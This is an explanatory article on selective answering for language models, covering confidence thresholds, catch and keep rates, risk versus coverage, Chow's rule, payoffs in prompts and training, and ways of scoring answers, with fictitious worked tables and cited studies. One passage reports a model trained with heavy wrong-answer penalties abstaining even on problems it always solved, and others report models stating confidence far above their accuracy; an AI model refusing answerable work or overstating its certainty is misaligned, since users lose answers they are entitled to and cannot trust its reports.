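# Selective answering: choosing a confidence threshold that catches wrong answers and keeps right ones

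## Releasing or withholding an answer: the four outcomes

In selective answering, a system answers every question, scores each answer by how likely it looks to be right, and releases only the answers whose scores reach a threshold. When it withholds an answer, it may send it to a human reviewer, try the question again, or give no answer. Engineers first used the method in machines that read printed characters, and researchers still call it "classification with a reject option" or "selective classification". It matters for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because their wrong answers read as fluently as their right ones. No known score separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, so raising the threshold withholds more of both.

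A selective answering system has a model that answers questions, a detector that produces a confidence score for each answer, and a threshold score below which the system flags an answer instead of releasing it as it stands. The detector can be a separate program or the model's own report of how sure it is. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, the model wrongly answers "Sydney", and the detector scores that answer at 0.55. The system flags the answer if the threshold is 0.70, but releases it to the user if the threshold is 0.50.

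A score of 0.55 need not mean a 55% chance of being right. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues note in their survey, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), that accurately ranking the answers is often enough. The scale can also run in either direction. In *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026), low numbers mark the safest answers. Adding a minus sign turns such an uncertainty score into a confidence score without changing the order of the answers or any decision to release one.

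### One detector at one threshold

To measure how well a detector works, someone has to grade the model's answers, including those the system would withhold. For multiple-choice questions, the grader checks the chosen option. For open questions, the grader needs a fixed rule for when two wordings count as the same answer.

Each graded answer then falls into one of four groups. The system may release a right answer, as intended. It may flag a right answer, so that a user goes without it or a reviewer spends time on something that needed no correction. It may release a wrong answer, and the error reaches whoever relies on it. Or it may flag a wrong answer before anyone relies on it. In *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection*, Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević (2015) divide a classifier's output in the same way. Their ideal rejector flags every wrong answer and no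 right one, and their worst does the reverse. Practical systems fall in between. *Optimum Reject Options for Prototype-based Classification* (2015) calls flagged errors "true rejects" and flagged right answers "false rejects".

Here is a fictitious case. A model has answered 1,000 questions, 800 of them correctly and 200 wrongly. Detector A, with its threshold at one particular score, sorts the answers like this:

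| | Released | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right** | 680 | 120 | 800 |
| **Wrong** | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| **Total** | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

All the usual rates come from these counts. They differ in what goes on the bottom of the fraction.

| Rate | Definition | Detector A here | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | wrong answers flagged, out of all wrong answers | 180/200 = 90% | recall, sensitivity, true positive rate |
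| Keep rate | right answers released, out of all right answers | 680/800 = 85% | specificity, one minus the false positive rate |
| Coverage | answers released, out of all answers | 700/1,000 = 70% | acceptance rate |
| Selective risk | wrong answers released, out of all answers released | 20/700 = 2.9% | retained error |
| Generalized risk | wrong answers released, out of all answers | 20/1,000 = 2.0% | wrong-commitment rate |

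Without a detector, coverage would be 100% and one in five released answers would be wrong. Detector A reduces that error rate to about one in 35, but it also withholds 120 right answers.

In the table, a "true positive" is a wrong answer that the system flags, because the system is meant to detect wrong answers. Some authors treat right answers as the positive class instead, so their "true positive rate" is the keep rate.

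The two risks are also easy to confuse. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) divides the number of wrong answers released by the number of all questions, which gives generalized risk. *Jev-ToM* (2026), an evaluation of how well a model reasons about what other people know and believe, divides it by the number of released answers, which gives selective risk. On the same answers, Detector A would have a generalized risk of 2.0% and a selective risk of 2.9%. Generalized risk equals selective risk multiplied by coverage, so a reader who knows the coverage can convert one into the other.

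Catch rate and keep rate each look at one row of the first table, the wrong answers or the right ones. Coverage and selective risk mix the rows, and so they also depend on how often the model is wrong to begin with. If e is the share of all answers that are wrong, c the catch rate and k the keep rate, then

coverage = k × (1 − e) + (1 − c) × e

selective risk = (1 − c) × e ÷ coverage

For detector A, e is 0.2, which gives the 70% and 2.9% above. If the model got 400 of 1,000 harder questions wrong and the detector's catch rate and keep rate stayed the same, the system would release 510 right answers and 40 wrong ones. Selective risk would be 7.3%, two and a half times as high, although the detector would separate right answers from wrong ones exactly as well as before. Readers can therefore learn little about a detector from its selective risk unless they also know the model's error rate.

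### Moving the threshold

Changing the threshold changes the counts. The catch rate and keep rate at a given threshold, such as 90% and 85%, together form an operating point. The next table gives eight operating points for detector A and eight for a second detector, B, which scores the same 1,000 answers. These figures are also fictitious.

| Wrong answers caught (of 200) | Catch rate | Right answers A keeps (of 800) | A's keep rate | Right answers B keeps (of 800) | B's keep rate |
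|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 780 | 97.5% | 740 | 92.5% |
| 160 | 80% | 720 | 90% | 640 | 80% |
| 180 | 90% | 680 | 85% | 580 | 72.5% |
| 190 | 95% | 600 | 75% | 520 | 65% |
| 196 | 98% | 520 | 65% | 460 | 57.5% |
| 198 | 99% | 480 | 60% | 440 | 55% |
| 199 | 99.5% | 440 | 55% | 420 | 52.5% |
| 200 | 100% | 120 | 15% | 400 | 50% |

The threshold rises with each row down the table. A higher threshold can only add to the flagged answers, so the catch rate never falls from one row to the next and the keep rate never rises. The number of right answers lost for each additional wrong answer caught does change. Between the first row and the second, detector A catches 60 more wrong answers and loses 60 more right ones. When it goes from 180 to 190 wrong answers caught, it loses eight right answers for each additional wrong one. To catch the last wrong answer, A loses another 320 right answers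 and B loses another 20, and this is the only row where B keeps more right answers than A.

B catches 180 wrong answers and releases 580 right answers and 20 wrong ones. Its coverage is 60% and its selective risk is 20/600, or 3.3%, compared with 70% and 2.9% for A. Generalized risk is 2.0% for both because they release the same number of wrong answers. This measure doesn't reflect the 100 additional right answers that B withholds.

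Real detectors differ in the same way, and one detector can do well on some questions and badly on others. *Jev-ToM* uses the probability that the model assigns to its chosen answer as the score. The model got 40.0% of its answers wrong on OpenToM and 40.9% on SimpleToM. Releasing only the most confident answers, roughly half of them, lowered selective risk to 23.3% on OpenToM (48.8% coverage) but only to 35.3% on SimpleToM (48.9% coverage). These figures imply that the score caught about 72% of the wrong answers and kept 62% of the right ones on OpenToM, compared with about 58% and 54% on SimpleToM. Withholding the same number of answers at random would catch about 51% and keep 49%, so the score did only a little better than chance on SimpleToM.

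### From reading machines to risk and coverage

The trade-off first came up in work on machines that read print. Chow worked at the Burroughs Corporation on machines that had to identify characters despite worn printing and electrical noise. The design in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) had one channel for each character and a "rejection channel" for input that the machine should leave unidentified. One aim Chow considered was the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate.

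People who built recognition systems came to report the error rate and the reject rate together. Casey and Nagy (1966), whose system read printed Chinese characters, reported 1 percent errors with 7 percent rejects on new data. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) measured a recognition system's performance by both rates and derived a general relation between them. It also gave a rule for the best rejections, which depends on how serious an error is. *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) described rejection as the option of making no decision, and showed that a higher threshold means more rejections and fewer errors.

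Hellman and Raviv counted errors as a share of all observations, which is generalized risk. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) named the "risk-coverage trade-off" in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. They defined coverage as the average of a selection function, which in the simplest case is 1 for an answer the system releases and 0 for one it withholds. They defined risk as the average loss on the accepted cases alone, which is selective risk if a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and a right answer as 0.

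Dividing by the number of released answers makes selective risk more useful to someone who sees only those answers. But selective risk can rise when the threshold does, which generalized risk never can. If a slightly stricter threshold withheld ten more of detector A's right answers and no wrong ones, selective risk would rise from 20/700 to 20/690. Selective risk is also easy to lower in unhelpful ways. El-Yaniv and Wiener observe that a system that rejects everything has no risk, though strictly speaking the fraction is then zero over zero, and *Jev-ToM* treats it as undefined. A low selective risk therefore means little unless the coverage is also known.

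### Withholding a doubtful answer and refusing a request

A chatbot may decline to answer for reasons other than doubt. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention in language models, groups these reasons by whether they come from the question, the model's knowledge or human values. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) gives an example of each. The question of when the film *Casino Royale* came out is ambiguous, because more than one film has that name. A model cannot have knowledge of who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*, because the novel is invented. And a model should refuse, on safety grounds, to write a tutorial on picking a front-door lock, even if it could write a good one.

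A confidence threshold works best in the second case. A model that names an author for a nonexistent book is guessing, and a good detector gives guesses low scores. But the lock-picking tutorial may be accurate in every step, in which case a detector of wrong answers would score it highly and the system would release it. Harmful requests therefore need a separate check. Wen and colleagues make the more general point that it is hard to express whether a request is acceptable, or answerable at all, as confidence in an answer.

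Flawed questions are more varied. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets that include questions with unknown answers, too little detail, false premises, room for subjective interpretation or outdated information. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) focuses on questions that break a formal rule, such as division by zero, and separates them from questions whose correct answer the available evidence does not settle. A detector may well flag a direct answer to any of these, but retrying a division by zero will not produce a valid answer. The user needs to be told what is wrong with the question.

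*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared refusals for lack of knowledge with refusals for safety, using 213 sets of closely matched prompts. It found that the two look alike on the surface and partly share a mechanism inside the model. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity to recognize safety refusals also recognized knowledge refusals, with 80% to 86% accuracy. A classifier trained on knowledge refusals recognized safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy. A detector that relies on such internal signals may therefore detect harmfulness as well as doubt.

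Selective answering starts from a draft answer, so a grader can tell whether a flag stopped a wrong answer or withheld a right one. Wen and colleagues instead set out a table that scores abstention against human labels of whether the model should abstain on each question. If those labels mark all 1,000 questions in the example as answerable, then all 300 of detector A's flags count as excessive caution, including the 180 that stopped a wrong answer. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, train models to choose, before attempting a question, between solving it and handing it to a stronger system. Because there is no draft to grade, they have to judge those choices by sampling five attempts at each question and counting how many succeed.

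An evaluation of a detector should therefore count safety refusals separately from flags. If they were counted as flags, coverage would drop whenever users made more harmful requests, even if the detector and threshold stayed the same. In the example with detectors A and B, all 1,000 questions are harmless and answerable, and the 200 wrong answers are ordinary mistakes.

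## Deciding what a missed error costs

Detector A can run at any of the eight operating points in the table above, and the best choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer does if it reaches someone. A wrong date in a pub quiz only loses a point, but a wrong drug dose can kill, so a hospital would give up many right answers to stop one. Before setting a threshold, an operator has to decide how many right answers it would give up to stop one error, or set a limit the system must stay within.

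### Four targets for a threshold

If an operator can measure errors and lost answers in the same unit, such as money, the natural target is the lowest expected cost. A shop whose chatbot quotes delivery dates can estimate what a wrong date costs in refunds and what an unanswered question costs in calls to staff, then pick the threshold with the lowest expected total.

A service that promises a given accuracy needs a limit on selective risk. El-Yaniv and Wiener give the example of a system that answers as many cases as it can while keeping its error rate within 2%. A model that is wrong 1% of the time meets that limit without a detector.

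Some errors are too harmful to assign a number to, or come with a duty to find nearly all of them. A team that checks machine-written summaries of patient records might therefore require a minimum catch rate of, say, 98%. This limits the share of errors that get through, but not their number. If the model makes twice as many errors, twice as many will reach the reader at the same catch rate.

A ceiling on flagged answers suits a team whose reviewers can read only 300 of every 1,000 answers. It also suits a system where a flag can spoil a right answer, but there it should count only flags on right answers. The difference matters when the questions get harder. With 400 wrong answers in 1,000, as in the earlier example, detector A would flag 450 answers instead of 300. That is more than the reviewers could read, although A would still flag only 15% of the right answers.

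Among A's eight operating points, these targets lead to different choices:

| Target | Wrong answers caught (of 200) | Right answers kept (of 800) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost, if one error cancels out nine right answers | 190 | 600 |
| Selective risk of at most 2% | 190 | 600 |
| Catch rate of at least 98% | 196 | 520 |
| At most 300 flags | 180 | 680 |
| At most 5% of right answers flagged | 100 | 780 |

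Later sections explain how to meet a catch-rate floor or a risk ceiling on new questions, which takes more than reading a row from a table.

### Chow's rule

The cost target leads to a simple formula. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and a withheld answer earns nothing. L is then the number of right answers that one error cancels out. If an answer has probability p of being right, releasing it earns on average

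p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

Withholding it earns 0, so release pays when p is greater than (1 − p) × L. Collecting the terms in p gives p × (1 + L) > L, or

p > L ÷ (1 + L)

This is Chow's rule, after the 1970 paper on errors and rejections. An L of 1 puts the threshold at 0.5, an L of 9 at 0.9 and an L of 99 at 0.99. The total score is the sum of the scores for each answer, so making the better choice for each answer also gives the best total.

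*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) sets the confidence threshold first and derives the penalty from it. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If L = t/(1 − t), then 1 + L = 1/(1 − t) and L/(1 + L) = t, so the proposal is Chow's rule in another form. A t of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9, and a t of 0.75 gives a penalty of 3, although the paper prints 2.

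Kalai and colleagues made this proposal because most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". L and the threshold are then both 0, and a guess never scores worse than "I don't know". Only one of the ten popular benchmarks they list gives any credit for "I don't know". They want test instructions to state t. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) describes a later version of the proposal, in which a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention t. Subtracting t from each payoff and dividing by 1 − t gives the earlier payoffs, so the threshold is still t.

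The same arithmetic applies to rewards in training. *TIAR* (2026) points out that a reward of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining fixes the threshold at 0.5, however hard the questions are. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with larger penalties. At the start the model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, so the break-even penalty was 0.701/0.299, or 2.34. With a penalty a quarter higher, answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining only above 75% accuracy. The model passed that mark within 40 training steps and continued to answer 94% of the problems. With a penalty four times the break-even value, it needed 90% accuracy but reached only 77% to 80%, and it stopped answering. It abstained even on problems it had always solved, where Chow's rule would have given the answer, because it had learned to abstain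 in general rather than decide problem by problem.

### When a score is not a probability

Chow's rule needs p, the true chance that an answer is right. A detector's score can stand in for p only if the detector is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the answers it scores at 0.9 are right, and likewise for every other score. Kalai and colleagues reprint a comparison in which GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely match its accuracy before reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, and match it less closely afterward.

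Calibration alone doesn't make a detector useful. In the running example, a detector that scored every answer at 0.8 would be perfectly calibrated, since 80% of the answers are right, but a threshold of 0.9 would withhold them all. *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite case, a detector that gives every right answer 0.75 and every wrong one 0.25. Its scores are badly calibrated, yet a threshold of 0.5 would separate the answers perfectly. If the operator instead used the threshold of 0.9 from Chow's rule, the system would release nothing.

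### Telling a model the payoffs

If models could estimate their own chances of being right, an operator could state the payoffs in the prompt and let the model decide whether to answer. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 models, and one of its prompts tells the model to maximize its expected reward, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −100 for a wrong answer. Under Chow's rule, the model should then answer only when its chance of being right is above 99%.

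In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) combined payoffs with other instructions. They asked the model for an answer and a confidence, told it that a right answer scores +1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" +0.4, and gave it five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. If the model abstained, they prompted it again for its best guess to see whether the abstention had stopped an error. Because abstaining scores 0.4, releasing an answer with probability p of being right has the higher expected score when p − (1 − p) exceeds 0.4, so the threshold is 0.7.

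With the I-CALM prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 56.4% of the questions in PopQA, a factual question set that includes many obscure subjects. Its catch rate was 63.6% and its keep rate was 80.8%. Withholding the same number of answers, starting with those of lowest stated confidence, did slightly better, with rates of 66.0% and 82.2%. On Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Llama-3-8B, I-CALM did better than this kind of ranking. Under the prompt's payoffs, however, GPT-5 mini answered far too often. It got 35.5% of its released answers wrong, so each one earned 0.645 − 0.355 = 0.29 points on average, less than the 0.4 for abstaining.

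Zong and colleagues also gave GPT-5 mini some extreme payoffs. The table compares its behaviour with the threshold that Chow's rule would set:

| Right | Wrong | Abstain | Threshold under Chow's rule | Catch rate | Keep rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 0.70 | 48.1% | 90.0% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 0.01 | 40.0% | 94.2% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 0.99 | 47.4% | 90.6% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | release nothing | 77.6% | 67.7% |

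The top row differs from the earlier result with the same payoffs, apparently because this test left out the five principles. A penalty of 100 should have stopped all but near-certain answers, but the catch rate barely changed. A reward of 40 for abstaining had a strong effect, but the model still released two thirds of its right answers, even though each one earned 39 points less than abstaining would have.

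In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also found that changing the penalty had little effect. They varied it from 0.1 to 100, and the models still answered almost everything. The researchers then applied Chow's rule to each model's stated confidence. On HLE, a set of very hard questions, this raised the average score of all ten models at penalties of 10 or more, but every score stayed below zero, the score for never answering. The stated confidence was far too high for the rule to work well. Gemini-3-Flash, for example, reported 89% confidence on average, and the typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy was about 50 percentage points.

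Moon's experiments on 12 versions of small open models showed that a prompt's wording can affect abstention more than the value of t. With t at 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line included, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. An operator who saw only the 91% rate might think the models were applying the threshold.

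Moon also applied the threshold outside the model, to a confidence score recalibrated with graded answers. As t rose, coverage fell as it should, from 46% at 0.5 to 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. But the recalibration has to suit the questions. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA, another set of factual questions, and used it on PopQA with t at 0.75, the system scored worse than if it had withheld every answer.

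### Choosing a threshold from graded answers

An operator with enough graded answers doesn't need probabilities to find the cheapest threshold. It can add up the payoffs at each operating point. With L at 9, the total is the number of right answers kept minus nine times the number of wrong answers missed:

| Wrong answers caught | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 780 − 900 = −120 | 740 − 900 = −160 |
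| 160 | 720 − 360 = 360 | 640 − 360 = 280 |
| 180 | 680 − 180 = 500 | 580 − 180 = 400 |
| 190 | 600 − 90 = 510 | 520 − 90 = 430 |
| 196 | 520 − 36 = 484 | 460 − 36 = 424 |
| 198 | 480 − 18 = 462 | 440 − 18 = 422 |
| 199 | 440 − 9 = 431 | 420 − 9 = 411 |
| 200 | 120 − 0 = 120 | 400 − 0 = 400 |

Both detectors score highest when they catch 190 wrong answers. Without a detector, the system would score 800 − 1,800 = −1,000. Detector A's total stays within 50 points of its best when it catches between 180 and 198 wrong answers, so a threshold slightly off the best one lowers its total only a little.

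These sums agree with Chow's rule. When A goes from catching 180 wrong answers to catching 190, it flags 90 more answers, of which 80 are right. That is 89%, just under the 90% required for release, so flagging them is worthwhile. Going from 190 to 196 would flag another 86 answers, of which 80, or 93%, are right, so the system should release them.

The catch-all threshold is the loosest threshold that flags every wrong answer in a graded sample. At A's catch-all threshold, the system releases 120 right answers and no wrong ones, so it scores 120. Catching the last wrong answer is worthwhile with A only if one error does more harm than losing 320 right answers, and with B only if it does more harm than losing 20. B is therefore the better detector when errors are very harmful. When L is 100, A's best score is 340, with one error missed, while B scores 400 with none missed. Their best scores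 are equal when L is 40.

An operator who would refuse to give up 320 right answers to stop one error has a finite L, and with detector A should use a looser threshold than the catch-all one. This holds even if the operator says, as people often do, that no error is acceptable. Taken literally, that statement makes L infinite and leaves the catch-all threshold as the only choice.

### When zero error is possible

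In theory, a system can sometimes avoid all errors and still answer most questions. El-Yaniv and Wiener proved this for a noise-free setting, in which a fixed rule determines every correct label and that rule is on a finite list of candidates. The system discards every candidate that gets a training example wrong, and answers a new case only if all the remaining candidates agree.

Suppose each candidate rule calls a whole number from 1 to 100 "high" if it is above some whole-number cutoff. If the training examples show that 40 is low and 45 is high, the cutoff must be between 40 and 44. The system can then label every number except 41 to 44, where the remaining candidates disagree. The true rule is never ruled out, so a unanimous answer is always right. As the number of training examples grows, the guaranteed limit on the share of withheld cases shrinks in proportion. No other error-free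 method can answer more. This method uses agreement among candidates rather than a threshold on a confidence score.

The guarantee can fail when there are infinitely many candidate rules. For rules that divide the data with a straight line, or its equivalent in more dimensions, El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a case in which an error-free system has to withhold every answer. They also show that useful coverage is possible for some kinds of data, including mixtures of bell-shaped distributions.

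Noise causes a deeper problem, because if identical cases can have different labels, even the best rule gets some of them wrong, and the system might discard that rule over a single training example. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2015), in *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification*, say that perfect classification is then impossible in general, and they aim for a weaker guarantee. Their system keeps every rule whose training error is close to the lowest and answers when they all agree. With high probability, each answer it gives matches the best rule's answer, but the best rule may itself be wrong.

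Language models face this kind of noise, because questions can be ambiguous and graders make mistakes. Also, no one has a finite list of candidate rules that is sure to include a perfect one. In the running example, a single grading mistake could explain A's poor result at the threshold that catches every error. If the highest-scoring answer marked wrong was in fact right, A could catch all 199 remaining errors and keep 441 right answers instead of 120.

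### What happens after a flag

So far a flagged answer has earned nothing, as if the system simply stayed silent. If something else follows the flag, the best threshold changes. Subramani and colleagues give a more general form of Chow's rule, in which each of the four outcomes has its own payoff. Let G be what the system gains by flagging a wrong answer instead of releasing it, and H what it loses by flagging a right one. Release then pays when

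p > G ÷ (G + H)

With silence, G is L and H is 1, which gives the original rule. The next table keeps L at 9 and compares silence with three hypothetical alternatives. In the first, the model tries again and the system releases the new answer unchecked, which corrects 30% of the flagged wrong answers and makes 10% of the flagged right ones wrong. In the second, a stronger model answers instead and gets 95% of the flagged questions right, whether or not the original answer was right. In the third, a reviewer who never makes mistakes checks the flagged answers, with 0.2 points deducted for each check.

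| After a flag | G | H | Release above | A's best number caught | A's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 9 | 1 | 0.90 | 190 | 510 |
| Second attempt | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 180 | −580 |
| Stronger model | 9.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 196 | 722 |
| Reviewer | 9.8 | 0.2 | 0.98 | 199 | 878 |

When flagged answers get better help, a needless flag does less harm, so the threshold should be stricter. An unchecked second attempt does much worse here than giving no answer, because most of the wrong answers stay wrong and still go out. The detector would have to score the new answers too. The reviewer gives the best result but has to read 559 of the 1,000 answers. If the team can read only 300, A has to go back to catching 180 wrong answers, and the total falls to 740.

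A flag can also directly damage a right answer. *HALMES* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in models that describe pictures and sometimes mention objects that aren't there. A common remedy, contrastive decoding, compares the model's usual word probabilities with a second set, obtained from a distorted picture, for instance, and makes words that the second set favours less likely. Applying it to every word fixes some descriptions but spoils others. HALMES adds a detector that measures how much the model draws on the picture and on the text as it writes, and applies the remedy only when the passage looks risky.

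Hu and colleagues capped the false alarms instead of estimating the harm from missed errors. They looked for the highest catch rate among thresholds that flagged at most 5%, 10% or 15% of normal passages. For detector A's eight operating points, the same caps would allow catch rates of up to 50%, 80% and 90%, respectively.

A looser cap on false alarms lets HALMES catch more errors, but it led to worse descriptions in testing. The share of descriptions that mentioned a nonexistent object was 31% with a 5% cap, 46% with a 10% cap and 49% with a 15% cap, so HALMES uses the 5% cap. It turns the remedy on at one threshold and off at a lower one, and changing the gap between them under the 5% cap also raised the share, to between 41% and 46%. In a separate test on 100 pictures, the remedy was active for about 70% of the steps in which the model chose its next piece of text, even though false alarms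 were limited.

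## The scores and graded answers a threshold needs

Detectors A and B came with scores and grades. A real operator has to choose how to score answers, and the choice depends on how much access it has to the model and how much computing it can use for each answer. It also has to grade a sample of answers before it can set a threshold, and some of those grades will be wrong.

### How each score works

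A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a number called a logit for each possible next token. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. If the logits for options A, B, C and D are 4, 2, 1 and 0, and all other tokens are negligible, A gets a probability of 54.6 ÷ 65.7, or 0.83. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, used this probability as the confidence score for multiple-choice answers. They told each model to reply with a letter, searched the reply for that letter and recorded the letter's probability.

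A longer answer has many token probabilities, and how a detector combines them affects how the answers rank. Multiplying them penalizes length. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35, while two tokens at 0.8 each give 0.64. Averaging their logarithms removes this penalty and ranks the ten-token answer first. Both scores take almost no extra computation, since the model computes the probabilities anyway, but the provider has to release them. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, could get them for only two of nine models. The GPT-5.4 service used in *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) did not release them.

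The model's own estimate of the probability that its answer is true, often written P(True), requires a second call to the model. A program gives the model the question and its answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and records the probability that the next token is "True" or "Yes".

Getting a model's stated confidence requires only its text output. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked models to answer a question and then give their confidence as a whole number from 0 (no confidence) to 100 (absolute certainty).

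Agreement across samples also works on any model. Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, asked each question five times, with a setting that makes the model choose its words partly at random. They took the commonest answer and computed the entropy of the five:

entropy = −Σ p × log p

Here p is the share of samples that give a particular answer, and the sum runs over the different answers. The entropy is 0 if all five samples agree and 1.61 if all five differ. It is 0.67 if three samples name Canberra and two name Sydney.

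A program can compare numbers or option letters directly. If it compared free text the same way, it would count "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" as three different answers, and the entropy in this example would double to 1.33. Semantic entropy avoids this by first grouping answers with the same meaning. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) put two answers in one group if each implied the other. Some versions of semantic entropy weight the samples by their probabilities instead of counting them.

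A probe uses the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Phillips and colleagues recorded the activations for each question and trained a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, to predict whether the model's answer was right. Training requires graded answers and access to the model's internals, but the trained probe takes almost no compute to run. Because its input depends only on the question, it would give two different answers to the same question the same score.

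A second model can also check the answer. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have it read the first model's answer without writing anything, and record the probability it gives to each token. For an answer of T tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_T,

cross-model perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + … + log p_T) ÷ T)

A high value means the second model gives the answer a low probability. In the paper's example, Llama-3-8B wrongly answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and Qwen2.5-7B gives the token "1942" a low probability. The paper also tests cross-model entropy, which measures how widely the second model spreads its probabilities at each token.

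| Score | Access to the answering model | Cost beyond the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | token probabilities | almost none |
| P(True) | token probabilities | one short call |
| Stated confidence | text | a few more tokens |
| Agreement across samples | text | several more answers |
| Semantic entropy | text, sometimes token probabilities | several more answers, plus comparisons of meaning |
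| Probe | internal activations | graded answers for training, then almost none |
| Cross-model perplexity | text | one pass through a second model |

Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, estimated some of these costs for Qwen3-32B on tasks where the answer is a short label. Asking the model to state its confidence cost 1.7 times as much as asking for the label alone, and taking four samples cost four times as much.

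### Only the order counts

A badly calibrated score can still work well if the operator sets the threshold from graded answers instead of Chow's rule, because then only the order of the scores matters. For example, if all the scores are between 0 and 1, the system releases the same answers after the operator squares both the scores and the threshold.

AUROC measures only how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

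Plaut and colleagues tested 15 chat models on five question sets, measuring calibration and how well the models' confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones (AUROC). Most models gave probabilities above 0.95 even where they were right only 60% of the time. The AUROC still reached 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.83 for Llama 3.1 70B, but it was only 0.53 for Falcon 7B, the weakest model. More accurate models had a higher AUROC (correlation 0.81) but were no better calibrated (correlation −0.07).

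They then chose a threshold for each model from just 20 graded questions, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 2.5 to 27.9 points per 100 questions. GPT-4o, which had fewer errors to catch, gained only 1.5 points.

For the same reason, recalibrating a score seldom makes it a better detector. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, point out that any recalibration that keeps the order of the scores releases the same answers at each level of coverage. Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number, can change the order slightly when there are more than two options, but the benefit is small. Histogram binning gives every score within a range the same value, which makes detection worse by creating ties.

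### When many answers share a score

Suppose 100 answers share the score 0.9, and 95 of them are right. A threshold of 0.9 releases all 100, and any higher threshold flags all 100, so no threshold can separate the five wrong answers from the 95 right ones.

Stated confidence produces many such ties. Dai and Wang tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that each model's three favourite numbers made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported exactly 100 on 68% of questions and got 79% of those right, hardly better than its 78% overall. No threshold on this scale can flag the errors at 100 without flagging every answer. (If the figures hold for the pooled questions, the AUROC can't be much above 0.57. The paper reports 0.79, so one of the numbers may be off.)

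Merdjanovska and colleagues show that tied confidence scores can force a system to withhold many more answers to reach a required accuracy. When Qwen3-32B classified film reviews as positive or negative, it used only eight confidence values, and more than half of its scores were 95%. Withholding 23.6% of the answers gave 97.9% accuracy on the rest. To reach 98%, the system had to move to the next available threshold and withhold 39.7%.

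Their remedy averages the possible scores, weighted by the probabilities the model gave each digit. Suppose the model writes a score of 95, having given the first digit a 0.8 chance of being 9 and 0.2 of being 8, and the second a 0.7 chance of being 5 and 0.3 of being 0. The tens average 88 and the units 3.5, for a score of 91.5. With these finer scores, the system could reach 98% accuracy by withholding 28.1% of the answers. This requires token probabilities, which many providers don't release.

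Sun and colleagues tested other remedies. Across 25 combinations of model and question set, stated confidence typically offered six usable thresholds, and 58% of answers shared the most common value. Asking ten narrower questions about each case and combining the replies with a trained formula raised the typical number of thresholds to 228 and cut the share of answers tied at the most common value to 3%. But this took ten calls per case and didn't reliably improve the ranking of answers. Stated confidence had the better overall trade-off between risk and coverage in 12 of the 25 combinations, and the ten questions did in 10. Asking the model to state its confidence to three decimal places made the ranking worse in all six tests.

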